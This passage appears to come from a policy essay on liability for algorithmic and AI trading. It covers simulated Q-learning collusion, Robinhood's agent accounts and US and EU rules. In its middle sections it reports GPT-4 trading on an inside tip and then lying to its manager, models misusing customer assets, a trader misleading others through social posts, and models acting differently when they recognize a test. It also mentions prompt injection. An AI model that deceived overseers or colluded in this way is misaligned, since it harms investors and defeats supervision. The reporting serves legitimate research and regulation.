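In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, finds problems with all the main standards of liability. A standard based on intent doesn't cover accidental harm. Negligence requires a standard of reasonable care, which is hard to define when algorithms interact in unpredictable ways. Strict liability can punish firms for errors that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and some firms might respond by trading less, which would make it harder for everyone else to buy and sell.

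It can also be hard to determine what harm an algorithm caused. Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that opaque models undermine legal tests of causation as well as intent. Causation was hard to establish in the flash crash even without opaque models, because the large seller and the high-frequency traders both contributed to the fall. The judge in Coscia's case could not calculate the losses from thousands of anonymous trades, so he used Coscia's profit instead when deciding the sentence. Profit would not work as a measure of harm for a model that distorted prices without making money.

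Charging the firm with a failure to supervise avoids some of these difficulties. The regulator need only show that the firm's testing or monitoring was inadequate, much as the SEC did with Knight Capital's order controls. The CFTC already has such a rule for the firms it registers. In January 2017 it fined Citigroup $25 million for spoofing by its traders in US Treasury futures and for failing to supervise them properly. The same approach could work for a model. A regulator could ask whether the firm measured *R* for its own orders, how high it let the ratio rise, and who had authority to switch the model off.

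One objection is that firms may focus on good paperwork. A firm could run every test the regulator expects, miss a new kind of manipulation and owe nothing to the traders who lost money. To prevent this, lawmakers could keep the supervision duty but also require firms to give up any profit from misleading orders, whether or not they were careless, and reserve larger penalties for careless firms.

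The CFTC's supervision rule also does not apply to firms that it does not register, including those that Regulation AT would have added.

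## Experiments with trading programs that learn to collude or deceive

Nobody has yet prosecuted a firm over a manipulative pattern that its model learned on its own, but researchers have watched programs learn comparable behavior in simulated markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes the most detailed of these experiments, in which programs that learned by trial and error ended up trading much like a cartel, although they could not communicate. Other researchers have offered language models an inside tip, or filled a simulated market with language models to see whether they make the same trades.

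### A market with two learning traders

In each round of the simulated market, a new asset trades and then expires, like an option on its last day. Two informed traders know what it will pay. Noise traders place random orders, and information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. A market maker sees the total of the informed and random orders and sets a price that keeps both its inventory and its pricing errors small.

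An informed trader profits from the gap between the price and the true value, but its own orders narrow that gap. Suppose two informed traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each share either of them buys raises the price by one cent.

| Orders | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 400 shares | $8.00 | $1,600 each |
| Both buy 300 shares | $6.00 | $1,800 each |
| One buys 450, the other 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

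When each trader buys 400 shares, neither can gain by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive result. Both would earn more by buying only 300 each, as a cartel would, but then either could gain at the other's expense by buying 450.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where the traders' average profit *π* falls between the competitive profit *πᴺ* and the cartel profit *πᴹ*:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

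Traders who earned $1,750 each in the example would have a Δ of 0.75. The programs in the study reached a Δ of about 0.75 when there was little random trading, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. A high Δ can correspond to a modest increase in profit, because even a perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more in the example than traders who compete.

### The learning rule

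The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of every possible order in every situation. A situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's true value and the current true value. With 31 price levels, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table has

31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries

After each round the program updates the entry for the order it has just placed:

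new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

The weight on new experience, *α*, was 0.01 in the main experiments. The factor *ρ*, which sets how much future profits count, was 0.95. Suppose the program's estimate for buying 300 shares is $35,000. It buys them, earns $1,800 and arrives in a situation where its best entry is $36,000. The new estimate is

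0.99 × $35,000 + 0.01 × ($1,800 + 0.95 × $36,000) = $35,010

One good round therefore raises the entry by only $10. The program usually picks the order with the highest entry, but early in training it often picks one at random, so that it also learns about orders with low entries. The share of random choices gradually falls to zero. The rule includes no term for a rival, and the program has no information that one exists.

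The economists ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and stopped each session only when both programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds. This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

### Learned punishment

When there is little random trading and many investors are insensitive to information, the price in one round is a good guide to how much the informed traders bought. In these markets the programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one, which economists call a price-trigger strategy. This strategy can sustain a cartel among people because anyone who trades too much expects the others to retaliate.

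The programs learned this strategy without any such reasoning. Large orders did well at first, when the rival was choosing mostly at random. Once both programs regularly placed large orders, their profits shrank and the estimates for those orders fell. Small orders eventually had the highest estimates after a moderate price move. Because small orders also cause moderate price moves, the programs kept returning to this situation, and the estimates for small orders kept rising. After a large price move, a large order still had the highest estimate.

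To check this explanation, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected random order after training. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% led to similar bursts of aggressive trading in the next round and weaker ones in the round after. The researchers also forced one program to trade more for a single round. It gained at the other's expense, and then both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

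The most convincing test was to delete the last round's price from the programs' memory. Without it, the programs could not learn to react to a large price move, and Δ fell to zero.

### Shared learning errors

Heavy random trading hides the informed traders' orders, so a price trigger no longer works. The programs still earned more than they would have by competing, because they made the same mistake in learning.

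Suppose both programs buy 400 shares, and each has a current estimate of $32,000 for doing so. Noise traders happen to buy 2,000 shares in the same round, which raises the price by another $20. Each program loses $6,400. If the best estimate in the next situation is also $32,000, the new estimate is

0.99 × $32,000 + 0.01 × (−$6,400 + 0.95 × $32,000) = $31,920

If the estimate for a smaller order is $31,950, the program switches to that order and stops collecting the results that would have shown the loss was bad luck. If the noise traders had sold 2,000 shares instead, the estimate for 400 shares would have risen to $32,080. The program would have kept buying 400 shares, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and it affects large orders most because they lose the most in a bad round. Both programs end up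 placing small orders, and each profits because the other does so too.

Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to trade more in a noisy market, it earned more in that round, the other did not react, and the first then returned to its small orders. The arrangement lasted because both programs had wrongly learned to avoid a better order, not because either punished the other for trading more.

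Changes to the market affect the two kinds of collusion differently.

| Change | Learned punishment | Shared learning errors |
|---|---|---|
| More random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| More informed traders, up to nine | Less collusion, from four traders on | Less collusion |
| More weight on future profits | More collusion | Almost no effect |
| Few information-insensitive investors | Does not occur | Still occurs |

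Under either kind of collusion, prices reflect less information and the market becomes less liquid, so an order of a given size moves the price further. In the main experiment with little random trading, each program earned about 54 units a round, nearly all of it from information-insensitive investors, a group that includes retail investors who trade on price charts. With heavy random trading, these investors lost about 88 units a round and noise traders lost about 20.

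Regulators cannot just require simpler programs. A shorter memory could keep programs from learning punishment strategies, but the economists warn that it could also worsen the learning errors. In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein suggests that regulators look at how concentrated AI technology and data are in a few firms. He adds that similar algorithms make collusion easier but are not necessary for it.

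### Which controls would notice the collusion

An order limit would not stop these programs, because they collude by placing smaller orders than competitors would, and even their aggressive phases consist of ordinary competitive trading. They would pass a conformance test because every message they send is valid. Identifiers would not draw attention to them because no single order is suspicious.

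Surveillance at one firm would probably find nothing either. The programs do not cancel large orders as Coscia's did, and a firm that trades modestly on good information looks prudent. An investigator with the whole market's records might notice that two firms both start trading aggressively after an unusual price move. But news also makes many firms trade aggressively at once, so the investigator would have to look for price moves that news did not cause. Shared learning errors are even harder to find because the programs do not react to each other. The investigator would have to show that prices respond less to information than they would in a competitive market, which requires a good estimate of how such a market would behave.

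Data from the whole market has exposed possible collusion among people before. Dou and colleagues cite 1994 research by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz, who asked why Nasdaq's market makers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Using only even eighths kept the difference between a dealer's buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Outsiders could see the missing prices in the quotes without reading anyone's messages, but a pattern in order sizes is much less obvious.

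Testing may be more promising than surveillance. A firm could repeat the forced-deviation experiment in the simulations that RTS 6 already requires, using copies of its own program as the rivals. It could not include a competitor's program, but a supervisor could ask several firms to connect their programs to one simulator, without handing over any code, and then force one program to trade more.

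### How realistic is the simulated market?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. The disagreement is largely about terminology, because the Wharton paper defines collusion by what traders do and earn and explicitly separates this from the legal meaning. Brown's objection is strongest for the learning errors, which the paper concedes might not count as collusion as an influential earlier study of pricing algorithms uses the term. The choice of word doesn't change what investors lose, but it matters in court, where liability often depends on an agreement or on intent.

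The length of the training is a more serious problem. At one round a second and six and a half hours of trading a day, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take more than 8,000. The economists reply that firms do not train such programs in live markets. Hedge funds often train them in simulated markets first, where billions of rounds are practical.

This only partly answers the objection. The two programs in the experiment trained against each other, whereas rival firms would train theirs separately. Learned punishment depends on each program having adapted to the other, so it seems unlikely to appear as soon as two separately trained programs meet. Learning errors could arise more easily, because a program can learn to avoid large orders in any sufficiently noisy simulator.

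The market is also very simple. Its traders know the asset's exact value and remember only one round. When some of these simplifications were tested, a longer memory strengthened learned punishment, and the results held when the market maker also used Q-learning. The economists describe the study as a proof of concept and call for larger models based on market data and more advanced learning methods.

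There is much less evidence from real markets. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, though the AFM found no trading programs that used the technique among the Dutch firms it surveyed in 2022. They also cite a study that found that AI-driven strategies earn most of their profits from retail investors who trade on price charts. Similar investors lost money in the low-noise simulation, but a single skilled trader could earn such profits without colluding.

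### Language models with an inside tip

Q-learning programs cannot lie about their trades because they produce only orders, but a language model can also write a false report to its manager. In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the role of a stock trader at a simulated firm. The model received an inside tip about a company and was clearly told that management did not approve of insider trading. Without being told to break the rule or hide anything, it traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

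A Bank of Italy researcher reported failed attempts to replicate the insider trading before their team got models to misuse customers' assets in a scenario of its own. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa, Coletta and colleagues, 2024) tested how models would act as the chief executive of a financial firm that could use those assets to pay its debts. GPT-4o misused the assets in every baseline run, while o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, behaved much better. When asked directly, all the models could explain the duty to protect customers' assets. A written exam like the one FINRA gives to developers would therefore reveal little about how such a model trades.

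Later models differ widely in how often they trade on an inside tip. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) tested six leading models on the insider-trading scenario at several temperatures, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. At every temperature, the Claude and GPT models refused to trade on the tip. DeepSeek and Qwen traded on it in about 3% to 5% of runs at temperature 0 and in about 30% to 50% at 0.7. Mistral's model traded on it often, but less often as the temperature rose.

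Wording mattered even more in a second study, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), where superficial changes raised three models' violation rates from zero to between 70% and 88%. Another posting of the study, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, describes 36 versions of the same dilemma, with changes that included new character names, different punctuation and rewritten sentences.

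These findings are relevant to the European testing rules. A firm that tested DeepSeek at temperature 0 and then used it at 0.7 would have underestimated its violations by a factor of about ten. Under ESMA's broad definition of a material change, a firm might have to retest a trading agent after merely rephrasing its instructions.

The models' refusals are also weaker evidence than they seem. The original scenario has been public for years, and *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (2026) reports that some newer models respond unusually to the published wording. They seem to have learned both the rule and a specific reaction to that text. A firm that relied on the published scenario could easily get an overly favorable result. The study recommends testing with groups of unpublished prompts.

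The insider-trading studies are good evidence that a model can break the rule, but poor evidence of how often it would in real trading. The AI developer Anthropic gives the same caution about the simulations it ran on newer models in the summer of 2026. Its researchers deliberately searched for failures and often adapted the details to the model they were testing, so differences between models may partly reflect how well the scenario fitted each one. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test.

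Existing controls would work better against insider trading than against learned collusion. An order based on inside information could be normal in size and correctly formatted, so order limits and conformance tests would miss it. But surveillance teams already look for purchases made shortly before a takeover announcement, and this check works whether a person or a program placed the order. Investigators can use the identifier on the order to trace the program, and the firm's logs should contain the message with the tip. They should rely on those logs and give little weight to the model's own explanation, because the explanation was false in the GPT-4 experiment.

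Deception is harder to detect when it takes place outside the order book. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model that posted on a social network. The trader learned to use the posts to mislead another program that traded on public sentiment, and increased its own profit by about 50%. Surveillance limited to the trader's orders would have shown well-timed trades but not the misleading posts.

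### When similar models make similar trades

Regulators and lawmakers also worry that many investors will use the same few models and buy or sell at the same time. This could happen without collusion or deception. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of many agents' stop-loss orders triggering at once, which it describes as a plausible risk that researchers have not observed.

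*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) found that stronger models tend to make similar choices in a game where 11 players each choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. The stronger models' choices had an average correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 with one another, while those of the weaker models were nearly unrelated. The game's measure of volatility fell from 1.00 with no strong models to 0.89 with one, then rose to 1.60 with six. It probably rose because several models tried to avoid the same crowd and formed a new one on the other side. The models herded less when all 11 players were strong, so the danger does not increase steadily with the number of strong models.

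The correlation can be much higher when models make forecasts. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), one study found that ten language models forecasting in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If *n* forecasters' errors all have the same correlation *c* with one another, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. Ten forecasters are worth 1.4 when *c* is about 0.68. An investor who consulted ten models and found that they agreed would have learned little more than from asking one.

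When trading models share an opinion, whether they destabilize a market depends largely on whether that opinion is correct. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), identical language models traded one asset alongside noise traders and a market maker. As the models replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value, because the models all recognized mispricing and traded against it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes the opposite case, in which models read the same misleading commentary and mispriced an asset together. The more capable models were also more alike in how they mispriced it.

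Other results are harder to reconcile. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers, and found that prices settled at the competitive level less reliably than among people. Model families also differed widely. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* summarizes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. But the survey also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions, so models that ignore one another can still trade alike if they are given the same ratings.

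Few of the controls in use would detect such herding, because each order can be small, valid and honestly labelled, and each firm monitors only its own trading. Identifiers would help less than they do with a single strategy that many brokers offer, because two firms can build different algorithms, with different identifiers, on the same language model. To connect them, an exchange would need another label for the underlying model. Whole-market surveillance could still detect the one-sided trading, and a trading pause could interrupt it even if nobody knew the cause, as happened in the E-mini in 2010.

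*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measured decisions made by language models and fed them into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated trades to cause a crash. It also tested the controls that market rules require and reports that none of the academic trading systems it rated had implemented them. If someone connected one of these systems to a real account, the broker's pre-trade controls would still apply, but they would check each account separately.

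In 2026, researchers at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) let leading models trade currencies live for six weeks without prescribing a strategy. HKU reports that returns ranged from a gain of nearly 10% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, and that some models traded far more often than others. These differences are some evidence that AI traders would not all trade in the same way, but the experiment did not test what happens when thousands of people use the same model.

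*AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that measured herding among AI agents in live trading or recorded coordination between firms in a live market. A suitable measure of herding has existed for decades. It compares the share of traders who are buying a particular stock with the usual share across all stocks, then subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce. If 50% of AI traders are buying in a typical stock but 80% are buying in a particular one, the difference is 30 percentage points before the correction for chance. A regulator could easily calculate this measure if it knew which accounts AI agents were trading, but order records do not generally show this.

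## Robinhood's accounts for AI agents and who answers for them

The US retail broker Robinhood knows which accounts AI agents use to trade, because customers have to open a separate account for an agent. It launched these accounts on May 27, 2026, and customers had opened more than 150,000 by late September. Robinhood's terms put the risk of an agent's orders on the customer. US regulators have not yet explained how far such terms relieve a broker of responsibility, or what responsibility the company that built the AI model has.

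### What Robinhood launched

In May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect an AI agent of their choice, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to its trading systems. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models operate external software. It gives the agent tools for tasks such as fetching a price or placing an order.

The agent can trade only with the money in its own account. Robinhood alerts the customer after every trade, shows the agent's activity as it happens and provides a button that disconnects the agent. Agents are supposed to preview orders "when appropriate", but a customer can tell an agent to trade without asking.

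The separate account does little to protect the customer's privacy. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once an AI company has this data, the company's terms apply instead of Robinhood's.

How well the account limits losses depends on what the agent may trade. At first, agents could trade only shares and could not sell short, so a customer could lose no more than the deposit. Finder reports that Robinhood has since added options and crypto. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. If an agent can use those strategies, a customer could lose more than the deposit.

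On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app, for people who do not want to connect one themselves. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the user chose among two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. The app asks customers to approve each trade unless they turn this setting off. Robinhood also plans "Loops", standing instructions that an agent can carry out overnight. Customers who want a Loop to trade while they sleep will presumably have to turn approvals off.

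Roberts reports that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's own figure is for uses of its tools. That is about 200 uses per account, and most are probably requests for prices and other information.

Several competitors offer something similar. Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that the broker Public started on March 31, before Robinhood, and that Coinbase and SoFi followed in June. Public's customers must approve an agent before it starts. Coinbase's customers can cap the size of trades and total spending, and SoFi's customers can test their rules on past data.

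### One order from prompt to exchange

Suppose a customer deposits $5,000 and tells an outside agent to buy $100 of a company's shares, without asking for confirmation, whenever the price falls by at least 2% in a day.

The AI company's model has to interpret this instruction, which does not specify whether to buy once a day or every time the agent checks the price. The agent checks every five minutes, and the share stays down 2% from 2 p.m. until trading ends at 4 p.m. The agent spends $100 if it buys once that day, but $2,400 if it buys at each of the 24 checks. If the share falls another 10% the next day, the customer loses $10 in the first case and $240 in the second.

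The agent can simulate an order and receive any warnings before placing it. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating and placing orders, so an agent might be able to skip the simulation. Even if it doesn't, simulating a single $100 purchase would probably produce no warnings.

The order then goes to Robinhood Financial, the customer's broker. A sister company, Robinhood Securities, clears the trade, making sure that the money and shares change hands. Market makers pay Robinhood for sending them customers' orders. The Information suggests that agents could reduce these payments if they react to news faster than people do, or make their orders more attractive to market makers if their strategies are easy to anticipate.

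A market maker may fill the order itself without sending it to an exchange. If the order goes to an exchange, the broker-dealer whose access it uses must apply the checks in the market access rule. Each $100 order would pass any sensible size limit. A check for duplicates might flag 24 identical orders, but purchases five minutes apart could easily be deliberate.

| Step | Who carries it out | Who is responsible |
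|---|---|---|
| Giving the instruction | The customer | The customer, who accepts all investment decisions as his or her own |
| Interpreting it | The AI company's model | Unsettled under securities law |
| Accepting and routing the order | Robinhood Financial | Robinhood Financial, for supervision, records and seeking the best available terms |
| Filling the order or sending it on | A market maker | The market maker, including for checks on orders it sends to an exchange |
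| Matching it with a seller | The exchange | The exchange, for its own price limits and trading pauses |

In this example, the model misinterprets the instruction, and interpretation is the only step for which securities law does not clearly make anyone responsible. Even if every later step worked correctly, the customer would still own 24 times as many shares as intended.

### The questions from Congress

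On June 23, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins with 13 questions and requested written answers by July 31 (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They did not name Robinhood, but they repeated almost word for word the company's statement that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

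The most important question for brokers was whether a customer's use of an outside agent limits the broker's legal duties. The duties listed in the letter included supervision, record-keeping, best execution (seeking the best available terms for an order) and Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when making recommendations.

The members also asked when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and what liability it has for its agents' trades. They wanted to know whether the SEC had approved the launches or required safeguards such as order-size limits and transaction logs. They asked about herding and "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Their last question was whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

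The letter encouraged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive technology, which the agency had withdrawn in 2025. The proposal is more relevant to the agents in Robinhood's app than to outside ones. Robinhood chooses which models the app offers and is paid for orders, so it may benefit from an agent that trades often, much as an Indian broker can benefit from a strategy it shares commissions on. Robinhood has less influence over an agent the customer brings.

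In *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, the blogger elmerdata.ai (2026) could find no public reply from the SEC by August 13, and there was apparently still none in early December. The SEC may have answered privately, and members of the minority party cannot compel a reply. But the lack of a public reply is a problem because Robinhood moved from outside agents to agents in its own app while the broker's duties remained unclear.

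### Whether existing duties are enough

In a speech earlier in May, before Robinhood's launch, Atkins called it "understandable but erroneous" to think that AI requires "an entirely new regulatory regime". The speech was published as *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026). He placed AI in a long line of tools that includes the telegraph and the ticker tape. The SEC would not dictate which models firms use, he said, but "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". In March, he had similarly described the SEC's duty to protect investors as "technology neutral" (Atkins, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*).

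There is a good case that existing rules already bind the broker in most of the ways that matter for the market. A broker must keep records, seek the best available terms, supervise its business and check orders before they reach the market, whether a person or a program chose the trade. Robinhood may be right that it does not monitor the agents, but it must still supervise the orders they send through its systems.

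Atkins's principle is less helpful in deciding who "deploys" an outside agent. The customer chooses it, writes its instructions and may pay the AI company for it, while Robinhood provides the tools that turn its output into orders. Both could reasonably be said to deploy it. His comparison with the ticker tape is also limited, because the tape gave investors prices but left them to choose their trades.

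The duty to act in the customer's best interest is the hardest to apply, because it depends on whether the broker has made a recommendation. Robinhood describes the agent's account as self-directed. According to Roberts, Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and considers their suggestions and actions comparable to what a customer might get from the internet or a friend.

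This argument is fairly strong for an outside agent that Robinhood did not choose. It is weaker for agents in the app, because Robinhood selects the models, supplies market data and advertises the agents as a way to "develop powerful strategies". An agent also differs from a friend who suggests a trade, because the customer normally has to place the trade the friend suggests. The product page for the in-app agents still calls them third-party agents that Robinhood does not recommend.

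Atkins is therefore probably right that the rules on handling orders don't need to be replaced. But the SEC could remove much of the uncertainty by stating when an agent's suggestion counts as the broker's recommendation. The answer could depend on who selected the agent, who supplied it and how the broker advertised it, so the SEC would not need to create a new regime or examine any model.

### FINRA's advice on AI agents

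FINRA has been more specific than the SEC, but its advice mainly covers agents that brokers use in their own business. In its December 2025 annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) warned that agents may exceed their authority and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to record its actions and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, it mentioned storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

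In the example of the 24 purchases, an investigator could use these logs to see the instruction, the version that interpreted it and the tools it used. But the report created no new legal requirements, so a broker that keeps no such logs would break a rule only if existing law required them.

FINRA's next oversight report, published on December 7, 2026, made stricter suggestions, including giving agents narrow access, keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, logging their activity in detail and making clear who can shut them down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

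The suggestion to keep agents out of trading systems is striking when brokers are inviting customers' agents to trade, but the difference is sensible. An employee's login may open many customers' accounts, and an agent with the same access could damage all of them. A customer's agent can trade in only one account, with money the customer has set aside. That limit is less reassuring when thousands of customers use the same model, because a single fault could affect all their accounts at once.

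FINRA's suggestion also does not fit every agent a broker might use. In January 2026, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* listed "trade execution agents" among the agents that FINRA's members were beginning to explore. Such agents cannot do their job without access to trading. The suggestion makes more sense for agents that summarize documents or answer questions, which don't need to place orders.

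The agents in Robinhood's app fall between a broker's own agents and a customer's, because they act for the customer but Robinhood provides them, using models from outside suppliers. FINRA's 2025 advice on suppliers could reasonably apply here. FINRA suggests that brokers investigate suppliers of critical systems before and during their use, keep an inventory that includes software versions, and check that contracts protect customers' data. An AI company is Robinhood's supplier when Robinhood offers its model in the app, but if a customer connects the same model from outside, the company is the customer's supplier and Robinhood may have no contract under which to demand information.

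### Outside algorithms under European rules

European rules are clearer about who answers for an algorithm from an outside supplier. ESMA says an investment firm that buys or outsources a trading algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. The firm must understand and control how the algorithm is designed, tested and run. Its contract with the supplier must give it enough information to demonstrate compliance, and it must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

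MiFID II also makes a firm that provides direct electronic access responsible for ensuring that its clients comply with the directive and the venue's rules. Clients that are themselves authorized investment firms share this responsibility. For other clients, ESMA considers the provider solely responsible and expects it to verify that they meet the requirements.

A European version of Robinhood's accounts might not count as direct electronic access. Under EU law, clients have this access only if they can control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market, and users of an ordinary brokerage app usually cannot. The rule on outside algorithms does not clearly apply either, because the customer is not an investment firm that has outsourced its trading.

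Another part of ESMA's guidance could cover the gap. When one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading. If only one of the parties is an investment firm, that firm is responsible for complying with RTS 6. ESMA seems to have had professional trading arrangements in mind, and the guidance is not binding. But if a national authority applied it to a retail customer's agent, the broker would be responsible for the agent's testing as well as for checks on its orders.

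That would be a heavy burden for a broker that accepts any agent. It could easily cut off a faulty agent's connection, but it would struggle to get test records from an AI company it has no contract with. The broker would probably end up approving only a few models, supplied under contracts that give it access to records. Customers would have less choice, but the broker could no longer describe the agent as entirely somebody else's product.

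The main difference from the US market access rule is therefore how much the responsible firm must know about an outside algorithm.

### What a disclaimer can shift

Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". This term can protect Robinhood against claims by the customer. If the agent misunderstands an instruction and buys $2,400 of shares instead of $100, Robinhood can point to the warning that agents make mistakes and argue that the customer accepted this risk. The customer would have a better claim if Robinhood caused the error, for instance by giving the agent a wrong price.

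Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that binds someone to waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or the rules of a body like FINRA. Robinhood therefore cannot use a disclaimer to escape its duty to supervise, and regulators can enforce that duty whatever the customer agreed to. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, also conclude that Robinhood's terms do not settle the regulatory questions.

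The same lawyers read the terms as suggesting that the customer is responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation the agent commits, but the terms alone cannot make the customer responsible. In a spoofing case, for example, prosecutors must prove intent, and accepting a broker's terms is hardly evidence of that. Other traders who lose money are not parties to the contract, so it cannot take away any claims they have.

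| What the agent does | Who is likely to bear the loss | Whose conduct a regulator could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads an instruction and buys too much | The customer | The broker's, mainly if the agent's choice counts as its recommendation |
| Sends thousands of faulty orders | The customer, and traders who get worse prices | That of the broker-dealer whose access the orders use |
| Follows instructions hidden in a web page | The customer | That of whoever planted them, and perhaps the broker's security |
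| Misleads other traders with its orders | The other traders | The customer's, if he or she knew of the pattern, and the broker's surveillance |

The SEC could fine a broker for poor controls without compensating anyone, as it did with Knight Capital. A disclaimer could therefore leave a customer with a loss even when the broker has broken a rule. Customers would be better protected if settlements with brokers included compensation for losses that proper controls would have prevented.

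Robinhood's records could help settle disputes. The company says its support team can review exactly what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. This should be straightforward for an agent in the app, but it is less clear how it would work for an outside agent, because the customer gives that agent instructions on the AI company's systems. Robinhood would see that the agent placed 24 orders, but might have to ask the customer or the AI company for the instruction that led to them.

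### Where the AI developer stands

The AI company can best see how its model interpreted an instruction, and it could correct a fault for every customer at once. Yet the members of Congress wrote in their letter that AI developers have so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework". When a customer connects an outside agent, the developer does not hold the money, execute the trade or have access to the exchange, so the duties that come with those activities fall on others.

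The developer might count as an investment adviser, which in US law is generally someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers of impersonal investment advice did not have to register. A developer could argue that a general-purpose model is closer to a reference book than to an adviser. That argument is plausible when a model explains what an option is, but much less so when it has read a customer's holdings, proposes specific trades and places them. The customer may also pay the developer a general subscription fee unrelated to trading, which makes it less clear that the developer is in the business of giving investment advice.

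The Husch Blackwell lawyers say the adviser could turn out to be the developer, the platform that deploys the system or the firm that licenses it to users. They think the SEC may decide this case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation, and they compare the question to the long dispute over whether developers of crypto software are liable for what users do with it. Until this is settled, customers cannot know whom to hold responsible, and cautious developers have little guidance on what to build.

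The press release that accompanied the House letter, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026), also refers to the legal responsibilities of "AI agents themselves". Making an agent responsible would achieve little, since it has no money of its own to pay a fine and its developer could replace it with a copy. Responsibility has to rest with a person or company that can pay for the harm or change the system.

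A broker is the obvious choice to answer for agents in its own app, because it selects the model and can negotiate with the developer. It could require the developer to keep logs, announce model changes and share losses caused by known faults. For outside agents, the broker could at least refuse connections from developers that do not provide usable logs. Regulators could require both measures under the broker's existing duty to supervise, without first deciding whether every maker of a general-purpose model is an investment adviser.

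## Which methods would fail for general-purpose AI agents

A broker can demand logs from an AI company and disconnect an agent that misbehaves, but it has no authority over what the agent does outside the brokerage account. Many agents can also send email, browse the web and run programs. Regulators designed their methods for programs that can only send orders, and some of those methods work much less well for an agent with other tools.

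### What makes trading controllable

Four features of the market let regulators oversee programs they have not read. Orders pass through a gateway, usually a broker's systems, in a standard format that gives the share, the price and the quantity, so one automatic check can handle orders from any source. The size of an order is a rough measure of the harm it could do, since an order for $10 million of shares can usually do more damage than one for $10,000. A licensed firm with its own capital controls the gateway, so a regulator has somebody to fine. The exchange also records every order, and the trader cannot edit that record.

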